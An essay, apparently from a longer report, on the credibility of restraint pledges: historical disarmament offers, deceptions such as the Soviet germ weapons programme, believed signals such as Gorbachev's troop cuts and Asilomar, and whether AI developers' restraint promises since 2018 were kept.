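The parties to the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 actually stopped testing. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to its nuclear tests. This put the United States under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The timing suited Moscow, which had just finished a series of tests, while the Americans were about to begin one. The Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn, but from November the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain all stopped for almost three years.

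Meanwhile, talks in Geneva on a permanent ban stalled over how to detect underground tests. The Soviet Union opposed on-site inspection because it feared spies might discover how far it had exaggerated its nuclear strength, according to Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023). A state can therefore refuse inspection to hide that it has fewer weapons than it claims, as well as to hide that it has more.

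For months, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev vowed not to be the first to resume nuclear testing. At the end of August 1961, his government announced that it would resume, and 49 hours later it exploded a bomb (Time's *Russia*). In October it tested a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. President Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation" (Realtime 1960s, *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*). Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later recalled that Khrushchev had told scientists of the decision on 10 July, so his public position was false for at least seven weeks.

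The Soviet Union's call to stop nuclear testing may have been sincere in 1958, even though it resumed testing in 1961. The U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61*, from September 1961, concluded that the Soviet military had been pressing harder for new tests. Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume first, which would have let them test while Washington took the blame. Khrushchev said he had acted "with an aching heart" because the West was threatening war over Germany (Realtime 1960s, *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*).

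Kennedy had also been studying whether to resume testing, and France, which was outside the moratorium, had begun testing in 1960. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* (2011) says that weapons establishments pushed hard for new tests throughout. But Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, found no strong lobbying for tests from British scientists or soldiers, and found the British government very reluctant. The moratorium had no inspectors and no penalty for leaving, so it lasted only as long as each government preferred it to testing.

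India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, which it described as peaceful, and openly tested weapons in 1998. Over those decades, India lost a war to China, China built a bomb, and India's government changed several times. Even if Nehru was sincere, other countries could infer little from his call about what his successors would do.

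### Proposals made to be refused

A state that plans to arm can safely promise to disarm if everyone else does, as long as it is sure they won't. On 30 November 1927, Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, addressed a League of Nations commission that was preparing a disarmament conference. He proposed that the commission start work at once on a treaty for complete disarmament and hold the conference by March 1928 (*Russia's Proposals*, in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past). *Time* magazine reported that he offered to disarm Soviet Russia completely within a year if all other nations did the same, so a single refusal would have cancelled the pledge.

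The historian Hugh Phillips writes that Litvinov had little hope of success, but that attending let him avoid the charge that the Soviet Union was blocking disarmament. He also ignored France's well-known demand for security guarantees before any disarmament. The French delegate repeated that demand, and the commission postponed the discussion. A newspaper of the time, preserved by Papers Past, called the proposal a trap that the delegates had avoided by not rejecting it with scorn. When the commission returned to the proposal in March 1928, it had little support beyond Germany and Turkey.

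The Soviet army had already set up a small laboratory in Moscow to study germ weapons. In 1928 a secret decree ordered a full offensive and defensive programme, as Zilinskas (2016) describes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. During the 1920s, Soviet and German troops also practised together with chemical weapons at a site near the Volga. Germany, the plan's main supporter, therefore knew more about Soviet preparations than most of the other governments at Geneva. The Soviet Union rearmed on a huge scale in the 1930s. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov announced that the country was "fully prepared" to answer gas or germ weapons in kind.

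Hardly anyone had believed Litvinov, and Time recalled that his critics called him a hypocrite, but they never tested his offer. As a weak state with powerful enemies, the Soviet Union might have gained a great deal from universal disarmament, and in 1928 Litvinov proposed partial disarmament, which would have been easier to accept. The evidence shows that he chose terms he expected other states to refuse and that his government was preparing weapons he proposed to abolish, but it doesn't show what his government would have done if the other states had agreed.

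The United States and the Soviet Union both proposed nuclear disarmament in 1946. On 14 June, Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to license and inspect nuclear work everywhere. No country could veto its findings. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would keep them until the whole system was working. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union with a draft treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months (Nuremberg Media, *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR*, 2021).

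Each side proposed a plan under which the other would take the main risk first. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and abandon its bomb project while the Americans were still armed. Gromyko's required the Americans to destroy their bombs with no assurance that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

Stalin had launched a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his telegrams. The United States kept building bombs too, and exploded one at Bikini Atoll 17 days after Baruch's speech. In 1946, two of President Truman's advisers told him that the country "must be prepared to wage atomic and biological warfare if necessary", according to a 2013 presentation by CISSM, the University of Maryland's security studies centre.

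The telegrams also show that the Soviet government improved its offer in response to criticism. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. By 9 November Stalin had approved a call for international inspection bodies. The Wilson Center cautions that this does not mean he thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

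Some Americans were also thinking about appearances. In a telegram of 26 June, one suggested offering to open all military establishments to inspection, not just nuclear ones (U.S. State Department, 1946). Soviet acceptance would be welcome, and a refusal would show everyone what Moscow's proposals were worth. The sender added that the United States should make the offer only if it could do so sincerely. A government can be willing to honour an offer and still make it mainly to embarrass a rival that will refuse.

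Accounts differ on who was to blame for the failure. Nuremberg Media presents Baruch's plan as an American bid for total control, which no Soviet government could have accepted. But American officials had worked on the problem before Baruch. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists five earlier proposals, starting with one by the physicist Niels Bohr in July 1944. The last of them, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. This earlier work makes it hard to dismiss the American effort as a pretence, although Baruch's terms made a Soviet refusal more likely. The evidence against Stalin is stronger, since his own negotiator thought Stalin would have built the bomb regardless.

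At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept it from taking effect. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

### Deceit from the start

On 3 February 1933, four days after becoming chancellor of Germany, Adolf Hitler told senior generals that building up the armed forces was the most important step towards regaining political power. On 17 May he told the Reichstag, the German parliament, that Germany wanted peace, had disarmed and had "more than fulfilled her treaty obligations". He accepted a disarmament proposal by President Roosevelt (Papers Past) and saw a British draft treaty as a possible starting point (Papers Past, *Disarmament Attitude Rouses Interest*). After the war, defence lawyers at Nuremberg submitted *Extracts from Hitler's Speech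 to the German Reichstag, 17 May 1933* as evidence of Germany's desire for peace.

Many listeners were relieved. One British newspaper thought it less risky to take Hitler at his word than to reject his offer. Most others wanted to judge him by what the German delegate did at the disarmament conference in Geneva, and The Times doubted that Germany had kept to the Treaty of Versailles as faithfully as he said (Papers Past, 1933). In June the exiled revolutionary Leon Trotsky (1933) called the relief a blunder, writing that people had expected a madman with an axe and felt better when they met a man with a pistol hidden in his pocket.

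*Hitler's "Peace" Speech* (1933), in New Zealand's Gisborne Times, reported widespread demands that Hitler turn his assurances into definite pledges. In the newspaper's view, he had also made any retreat at Geneva very awkward for Germany.

On 14 October Germany left the disarmament conference and the League of Nations, in protest at what Hitler called its humiliation by the other powers. In a referendum the next month, more than 95 percent of voters supported the withdrawal by the official count (German History in Documents and Images, *Foreign Minister Konstantin von Neurath Justifies Germany's Withdrawal*). A vote under a dictatorship is poor evidence of what Germans thought, but it shows that Hitler did not have to fear a political penalty at home for withdrawing. He could present the withdrawal as a defence of national honour. Germany then began a vast military build-up (United States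 Holocaust Memorial Museum, *Germany Rejects Disarmament and International Cooperation*).

The Soviet germ weapons programme of the 1970s was a more thorough deception because this time the state signed a treaty. In July 1969 Britain presented a draft treaty to ban germ weapons, and that November President Nixon renounced America's own. The Soviet Union opposed the treaty until 1971, then negotiated a text with the United States that left out the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection. The two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972.

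A few months earlier, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its germ weapons programme, according to Leitenberg (2014) in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Zilinskas dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971, which is also before the signature. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities. If ordered to prepare for a major war, some of them could have begun making thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year.

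Zilinskas traces the decision largely to the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov apparently saw that politicians would pay for genetic engineering only if it produced weapons. General Yefim Smirnov promoted the idea within the armed forces. Secrecy was part of the appeal, because rivals could not prepare for weapons they didn't know existed. A treaty without inspectors made the weapons easier to hide while the other signatories gave up theirs.

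Very few officials were cleared to know about the programme, so some of the diplomats who negotiated the treaty may have been sincere. A rival would therefore have learned little about Soviet intentions from how sincere those diplomats seemed.

It is unclear how far Soviet leaders believed they were only matching American cheating. Until 1971, American agencies fed Soviet intelligence false reports that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. A history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggests such reports may have encouraged the Soviet effort, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012). But in 2014 Leitenberg told Congress, based on interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, that the reports had not influenced the decision to violate the treaty. Zilinskas notes that security officers told the programme's scientists that America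 was still developing germ weapons, and that some may have believed it. The programme's most senior backers probably had better information.

Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when the director of one of its institutes defected in 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to end it. Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied that it existed. Kremlin documents published by the journalist David Hoffman (2010) show that the leadership debated how to hide it. Yet Gorbachev's cuts to Soviet forces in Europe are Kydd's main example of successful reassurance, so a leader may be trustworthy about one kind of weapon and lie about another.

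### The warning signs

Rivals could see some of this in advance. The table lists what each state stood to gain from the terms it proposed and whether others knew it was preparing to arm.

| Proposer | What the terms would have done for it | Preparations to arm | Did rivals know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1898 | Spared it the cost of new guns | Decision to acquire quick-firing guns | Yes, its ministers told France and Germany |
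| Soviet Union, 1927 | Abolished the armies of stronger powers | Early germ weapons work and exercises with gas | Germany knew of the exercises; others knew little |
| Germany, 1933 | Made other powers disarm or accept its equality | Plans for rearmament | They had suspicions |
| United States, 1946 | Let it keep its bombs until controls worked | Building and testing bombs | Yes |
| Soviet Union, 1946 | Removed the American bombs | Crash programme to build a bomb | Molotov, its foreign minister, hinted at it that October |
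| Soviet Union, 1958–61 | Stopped testing just after its own series | New tests, planned by July 1961 | Not until two days before the first one |
| Soviet Union, 1972 | Removed rivals' germ weapons, without inspections | Expansion of its own programme | Not fully until 1989 |

All seven proposals suited the state that made them. Favourable terms are therefore a poor sign of deceit, since few states would propose limits that only hurt themselves. A state's response when a rival asks for different terms is more revealing. Russia readily dropped its proposed limit on guns, which suggests that it no longer cared much about the limit. When critics attacked the Soviet plan of 1946, Stalin added inspection on paper but continued to build his bomb.

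An offer that ignores a known objection deserves suspicion too. Litvinov knew that France wanted security first, and his proposal would have been harder to dismiss as propaganda if it had offered some. Vague offers also deserve suspicion, and newspapers noticed the vagueness in 1933 when they asked Hitler for definite pledges.

Refusing inspection is a stronger warning sign, but it doesn't prove bad faith. The Soviet Union resisted inspection during the test ban talks, when its fears of spying were probably real. In 1971 both the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave on-site inspection out of the germ weapons treaty, although the United States was destroying its stocks. Without inspection, nobody would be able to tell which signatories were complying.

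Preparations to arm are the best evidence that a state's call for disarmament is insincere, but they are usually the hardest evidence to see. In 1961 the Soviet government's loss of interest in negotiating a test ban gave an earlier clue. According to the American estimate, this was evident from early spring, months before the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. But preparations don't always reveal deceit, because a state that wants joint restraint may still prepare to race in case the talks fail, as the United States arguably did in 1946.

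### Why these cases give no rate of deceit

These cases were chosen because the states armed, so they leave out states that urged disarmament and did not arm. If half of the calls in these cases were deceitful, it wouldn't follow that half of all calls for disarmament are. The list also omits any deception that nobody has discovered, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the rate among these cases.

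When rivals reject a sincere disarmament proposal and everyone then arms, the result looks much like the failure of an offer made for show. Historians can sometimes use private documents to tell the two apart, but documents on the Soviet decision of 1969 to 1971 remain secret.

The same bias affects the warning signs. Suppose that four in five deceitful states refuse inspection, and that a rival starts out thinking deceit and sincerity equally likely. If only one in five sincere states refuses, the rival should raise its estimate of deceit to 80 percent after a refusal. If three in five sincere states refuse, perhaps because they fear spies, the estimate should rise only to 57 percent. Cases of deceit can help establish how often deceitful states refuse, but the figure for sincere states has to come from states that kept their word.

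## When was restraint real, and did rivals believe it?

Governments, scientists and companies have sometimes given up real advantages for the sake of restraint. Their rivals believed some of them quickly, but others got little credit even after doing exactly what they said they would.

### Fewer battleships

The Liberal government that took office in Britain in December 1905 wanted to spend less on warships. In July 1906, it told the House of Commons that it would start three battleships of the new Dreadnought type that year instead of four (Hansard, *Navy Estimates, 1906-7*). It made deeper cuts to smaller vessels. A critic in the House of Lords complained that the number of new ocean-going destroyers had fallen from five to two and of submarines from twelve to eight (Hansard, 1906).

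For the next year the government pledged to start only two battleships, and to add a third if the coming peace conference at The Hague failed to limit armaments. Carlyon Bellairs, a member of Parliament, calculated in a question to the prime minister that a third of the year's armoured tonnage depended on the conference (Hansard, 1907). Germany then refused to discuss disarmament there, and Britain built the third ship. By July, according to Hansard, Bellairs was pointing out that Germany's three new armoured ships would carry 38 to 44 heavy guns, compared with 30 on Britain's three.

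German leaders thought Britain was trying to keep its naval supremacy for less money. A freeze would have had that effect, whatever the Liberals intended. The cuts also carried fairly little risk for Britain. It had launched the first Dreadnought in February 1906, no other country had one yet, and the Admiralty's board unanimously supported building fewer. In Kydd's model, such a small first step is weak evidence of restraint, because a state that meant to race later could take it too. Germany raised its own rate to four large ships a year in 1908. Britain started only two that year, then became alarmed and ordered eight in 1909.

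Winston Churchill tried again as First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, publicly inviting Germany three times before 1914 to take a "holiday" from building battleships (International Churchill Society, 2015). In March 1912 he said that if Germany did not build the three ships it planned for 1913, Britain would not build the five it would need in reply. He argued that Germany would thus get rid of five British battleships without a fight.

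The Auckland Star's *Holiday Proposal* (1913) reported that some Berlin newspapers thought the holiday's real purpose was to let British shipyards catch up on late work, while German yards that were short of work would have to close. The Taranaki Daily News (1913) quoted a German claim that carrying on would bleed the English white. Anyone who believed this had no reason to accept a holiday, because the offer looked like a sign that Britain was about to give up. Other Germans objected that a year without orders would cause a crisis in both countries' shipyards, which would have been a problem even if they had trusted Churchill completely.

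The society that honours Churchill does not doubt his sincerity, and he did press for talks in private. But the offer committed Britain to nothing unless Germany accepted, and it would have preserved Britain's lead. The naval race eased before the war mainly because Germany began to spend more on its army. Tirpitz (1920), the admiral who had built the German fleet, still described British policy as "encirclement" in *England and the German Fleet*, though by then he had his own record to defend.

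### An abandoned weapons programme

President Nixon gave up much more in November 1969, when he ended the American offensive germ weapons programme. Zilinskas writes that American and foreign reporters watched the stocks being destroyed between 1970 and 1972. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a small delegation to former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. The conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw a building much as the army had left it. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial.

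In one version of the Soviet story about a continuing American programme, the army had closed its laboratories but passed the work to universities and private companies, so touring army buildings could not disprove it.

American publications seemed to support the story. In 1970 a journal published by a US Army college ran a lead article on "ethnic weapons", engineered to harm only some races. In the Soviet Union, an article like that would almost always have meant that the authorities approved of the idea, so Soviet officers could easily read it as American policy. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals cited American defence budget documents as evidence that work on "genetic weapons" had gone on for years.

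Some Soviet officials had a reason to want the story of American deception to be true. Others in the defence ministry thought germ weapons were useless because the country now had so many nuclear weapons. They may have believed Nixon's renunciation, and Zilinskas thinks it may have strengthened their case. General Smirnov, who ran the Soviet germ weapons programme, therefore had to show that the Americans were lying or risk losing the argument.

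The United States also undermined its own signal by feeding false reports to Soviet intelligence. One channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general who secretly worked for the Americans. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff 2000) asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Even if the deception did not cause the Soviet expansion, it gave anyone in Moscow who doubted Nixon what looked like secret evidence. Then in 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had actually breached Nixon's orders by keeping some shellfish toxin, though the amount was trivial as an arsenal.

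Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons was sincere in that the programme did end. His advisers thought these weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, which made the promise easier to keep but the sacrifice less impressive to outsiders.

### Nineteen months without a test

In July 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that his country would stop all its nuclear explosions from 6 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined, according to the statement circulated by the United Nations. The United States did not join, but Gorbachev extended the halt. Soviet testing resumed only in February 1987, after the United States had carried out more than twenty tests.

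The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda, and Time magazine called the freeze "rather self-serving". Officials had reason to be wary, since Khrushchev had secretly prepared new tests during the 1958 to 1961 moratorium. They began to take the offer seriously in December, when Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that American inspectors could come to resolve questions about cheating if the United States stopped testing too. Moscow had refused such inspections for 25 years. In the summer of 1986, it even let private American scientists set up earthquake sensors near its main test site in Kazakhstan.

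Washington still refused to join when Gorbachev extended the halt again in August 1986. A State Department spokesman said a moratorium was "not in our security interests", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. This was a different objection from the charge of propaganda. If the United States wanted to keep testing whatever the Soviet Union did, it had the preferences of a player in a prisoner's dilemma, and evidence of Soviet good faith would not have persuaded it to stop. Calling the offer a trick was also easier to defend in public than saying that America preferred to test.

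The US government's own analysts saw signs that the moratorium was causing Gorbachev trouble at home. FBIS (1986), a service that monitored foreign broadcasts, thought he was aiming the moratorium mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. But it also noticed that he was making unusual efforts to justify it to the Soviet public and might be under pressure to resume testing. He would have had little reason to accept that trouble for a gesture made only for show, so this was some evidence that he meant it.

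In April 1986 Gorbachev answered the charge of propaganda by asking visiting members of Congress, "if it is propaganda, then why not catch Gorbachev at his word", the National Security Archive records. He was defending a wider set of proposals that included abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Reagan's diary shows that his first reaction to that plan was favourable, but Gorbachev could not see the diary. Savranskaya and Blanton write in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that to Moscow the US seemed to have offered nothing in return, and that a treaty on medium-range missiles was all Gorbachev could salvage from the plan.

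Reagan and Gorbachev signed that agreement, the Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in December 1987. It abolished a class of missiles and introduced new forms of inspection, and the Soviet side made most of the proposals for even more intrusive ones (National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019)). By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet.

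### Why true signals fail

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained many such failures in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). People tend to fit new information into what they already believe, so a government that thinks its rival is hostile will look for a trick in any concession. Jervis thought this was sometimes rational, because most evidence about intentions is ambiguous and nobody could interpret it without some prior beliefs. An American official who remembered 1961 had a better reason than prejudice to be suspicious.

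Jervis also found that governments think their rivals are more united and calculating than they are. Soviet officers may have made this mistake by reading one doctor's article in an army journal as a national plan. Governments also often assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious. British ministers thought Britain plainly needed the world's strongest navy because it was an island that imported its food. Germans saw that navy as a threat to their own trade, and an offer to keep its relative strength unchanged did not look like a concession to them.

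*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments in which Americans with different views of the world drew different conclusions from the same costly signal. The experiments used the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted inspections and limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least, so the signal drove opinion further apart.

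A calculation shows what that requires. Suppose a trusting listener thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a rival is sincere, and a suspicious one puts the chance at 20 percent. The rival then makes a concession that sincere states are four times as likely to make as insincere ones.

| Listener | Before the concession | After, if the listener accepts the four-to-one ratio | After, if the listener thinks pretenders would do the same |
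|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 60% | 86% | 60% |
| Suspicious | 20% | 50% | 20% |

If both listeners accept the ratio, the suspicious listener's estimate rises more, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 36. If only the trusting listener accepts it, the gap grows to 66. So in this example, the gap grows only if the listeners disagree about what the concession means, as well as about how far they trusted the rival to begin with. Even a suspicious listener who reads the signal correctly ends up at 50 percent, below the two-thirds threshold in the assurance game, and keeps racing.

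An experiment in *Quick on the Draw* points to another difficulty. A representative sample of the American public took the mobilization of even a small part of a foreign army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not take the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. The study calls this a negativity bias, but some of the caution may be sensible, because a hostile state has more reason to look peaceful than a peaceful state has to look hostile, and withdrawn troops can return.

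Both studies tested ordinary Americans. Governments have intelligence reports and professional analysts, but they also have generals whose budgets depend on the threat, as Smirnov's did, so it isn't obvious that governments read signals better than the public does.

### Cuts that rivals believed

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, without waiting for the West to act. He also said he would withdraw and disband six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and remove 10,000 tanks from Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union. These were the forces that NATO most feared in a surprise attack.

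The West came to believe Gorbachev in stages. Many Western Europeans were delighted, but the incoming administration of President George H. W. Bush spent months reviewing its policy. In January 1989 his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said that the Cold War was not over and suggested that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western allies. The divisions then began to leave, and Western satellites and journalists could observe the withdrawal. That autumn Soviet troops stayed in their barracks while one communist government after another fell in Eastern Europe. A leader who was only pretending to show restraint would hardly have let his own alliance collapse.

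Gorbachev had a strong reason of his own to cut the army, because the Soviet economy was in trouble and could not easily support such a large one. This made his promise more believable, because it gave him a reason to keep it. In other cases, rivals have discounted a concession that helped the side making it, as the Germans did with British battleships.

In September 1991 Bush acted first. The month before, hardliners in Moscow had tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and the Soviet Union was breaking up with thousands of small nuclear weapons scattered across its republics. On 27 September Bush phoned Gorbachev to tell him he was about to announce that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land missiles, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. Gorbachev called back on 5 October with matching Soviet cuts, according to History News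 Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts*. Experts quoted there call the exchange "the most spontaneous and dramatic reversal" of the nuclear arms race.

The exchange took eight days and included no treaty, inspectors or penalties. It worked because both presidents had come to fear stray weapons more than each other, so each would probably have wanted most of these cuts anyway. But American officials complained for years that Russia had not finished what Gorbachev and his successor, Boris Yeltsin, had promised, and without inspections nobody could settle such disputes.

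### Scientists stop, then start again

Scientists competing for discoveries have also shown restraint. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria.

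The signatories included most of the leaders in the new field, who had the most to lose from a halt. Berg had already put off an experiment with a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines in June 1976, and laboratories that broke them could lose their grants.

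No one is known to have broken the moratorium. Few laboratories had the skills and materials to do the work, and their scientists knew one another. A biologist who ran a forbidden experiment would also have had trouble benefiting from it, because getting credit meant publishing, which would have revealed the violation. The moratorium covered two clearly described kinds of work, and everyone expected it to be short.

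This worked less well when money was involved. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing others to clone the gene for insulin, which had obvious commercial value. The researchers used a piece of bacterial DNA that had not yet received final safety certification. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with approved material, but the episode led to a Senate hearing. No one at Asilomar could vouch for laboratories that did not publish, either, and by then the Soviet Union had secretly ordered its weapons scientists to take up genetic engineering.

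### A company and its condition

DuPont, an American company, was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which people used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. That year DuPont told Congress it would stop making CFCs if credible scientific evidence showed that they threatened health. It repeated the promise in newspaper advertisements in 1975.

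The condition left DuPont to decide which evidence was credible. For the next decade the company kept saying the science was too uncertain, and from 1980 it helped lead an industry alliance that lobbied against further regulation. It also cut back its search for substitutes, which would have been worth little while the cheaper CFCs stayed legal.

DuPont began supporting international limits on CFCs in 1986, the year after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of CFCs by 1999. The following February, three American senators wrote to remind DuPont of its old promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March 1988 that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel organized by NASA reported that ozone was already declining over the Northern Hemisphere and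 that CFCs were largely to blame. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

We can't tell whether DuPont would have stopped making CFCs on the evidence alone, because the evidence, the treaty and a new market for substitutes arrived almost together. DuPont may have kept its word as soon as the evidence was good enough, since its phase-out came after the panel's report and went beyond what the treaty then required. But its interests had also changed. The treaty would restrict its competitors too, and a shrinking supply of CFCs would create a market for the substitutes that DuPont was again developing. CFCs also made up only about 2 percent of its revenue.

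The promise was still useful because it gave the senators a text to quote, and Heckert had to defend his refusal in writing just before the evidence went against him. He would have had less to argue about if the pledge had set a specific test, such as a given loss of ozone confirmed by a named panel.

### What the believed cases share

| Case | What the actor gave up | How others read it | What settled the matter |
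|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1906–07 | One planned battleship, and some smaller vessels | As a way to keep supremacy cheaply | Germany built faster, and Britain followed |
| Naval holiday, 1912–13 | Nothing unless Germany agreed | As weakness or commercial self-interest | Nothing; the offer lapsed |
| United States, 1969 | Its germ weapons | Soviet officers said the work had gone into hiding | No inspection ever settled it |
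| Soviet Union, 1985–87 | Nearly 19 months of nuclear tests | As propaganda | Testing resumed; inspection made a different treaty possible |
| Soviet Union, 1988 | 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks | With hope in Europe and caution in Washington | Visible withdrawals and the events of 1989 |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1991 | Thousands of small nuclear weapons | With trust, within days | Shared fear of losing control of the weapons |
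| Biologists, 1974–75 | Two kinds of experiment | With trust, and others joined in | Publication, then guidelines tied to grants |
| DuPont, 1974–88 | Nothing until the end | With growing doubt | New evidence, a treaty and a market for substitutes |

Visible sacrifice helped convince rivals, but it was not enough. Nixon's destruction of germ weapons was at least as visible as the nuclear cuts of 1991, but it was less convincing because a germ weapons programme could fit inside an ordinary university or drug company, so no amount of destruction could show that nothing was left. A Soviet tank division, by contrast, is very hard to hide from a satellite.

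Cuts that take a long time to reverse are worth more to a rival than a halt that can end overnight. Gorbachev could resume testing as soon as he gave the order. Rebuilding six armoured divisions and moving them back into Germany would have taken much longer and given NATO plenty of warning.

Inspection persuaded even people who had dismissed everything else, as the change of mood in Washington in December 1985 shows. Yet many sincere actors did without it. Britain proposed no inspectors for its shipyards, the United States agreed to leave on-site inspection out of the germ weapons treaty, and neither side asked for it in 1991. These cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that when a state offers no inspection, its rivals should lower their trust only a little. They should give much more weight to an offer to admit inspectors, especially from a government that has always refused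 them.

In most cases where others trusted an actor's restraint, the actor's own interests had changed in a way they could understand. The Soviet Union needed to save money, both presidents feared loose warheads, and DuPont could hope to sell substitutes. But interests can change back. The INF Treaty, despite its inspections, ended in August 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it and withdrew.

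## Do AI developers' actions match their words?

AI developers have promised various kinds of restraint since at least 2018, and several of those promises are old enough to check. Most of the promises had conditions, as DuPont's did, and the companies usually kept the right to decide whether those conditions were met.

### Promises that competition wore down

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI addressed the danger of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It said it would stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

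OpenAI has never announced that a rival met this description. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, since former OpenAI staff founded it to build AI more safely and its best model is now about as strong as OpenAI's. The two companies still compete for the same customers. But OpenAI hasn't clearly broken its promise, because it alone judges which rivals are safety-conscious and how close they are to AGI.

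Elon Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause, published on 22 March 2023. Nevada had registered X.AI Corp., which became xAI, on 9 March, with Musk as its director. xAI didn't have a model yet, so a pause would not have held it back and would have given it six months to catch up. Musk later said he hadn't expected anyone to pause and wanted to go on record. He had warned about AI for years, so his concern may well have been real. But like Litvinov in 1927, he asked for something he didn't expect to get while preparing to do the opposite.

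In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far on controlling AI much smarter than people, over four years, and set up a team to do the work. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it had never come near 20 percent. The specific figure made the shortfall easy to notice, but OpenAI had never said how much the team would get each year, so it could always have said that the rest was still to come.

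Anthropic's early assurances are harder to check because the company apparently gave them in private. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, was among those who recalled Amodei giving them the impression that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. The closest written statement is in a March 2023 company post, *Core Views on AI Safety*, which says "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Anthropic gives this as a reason for not publishing some research, and makes no promise in the post about products. A year later it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said beat its competitors on most common tests.

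In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google pledged in writing not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both commitments in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and a Google colleague explained the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The pledge covered how AI would be used rather than how fast it would be built, but such competition is also the greatest threat to any promise to slow down.

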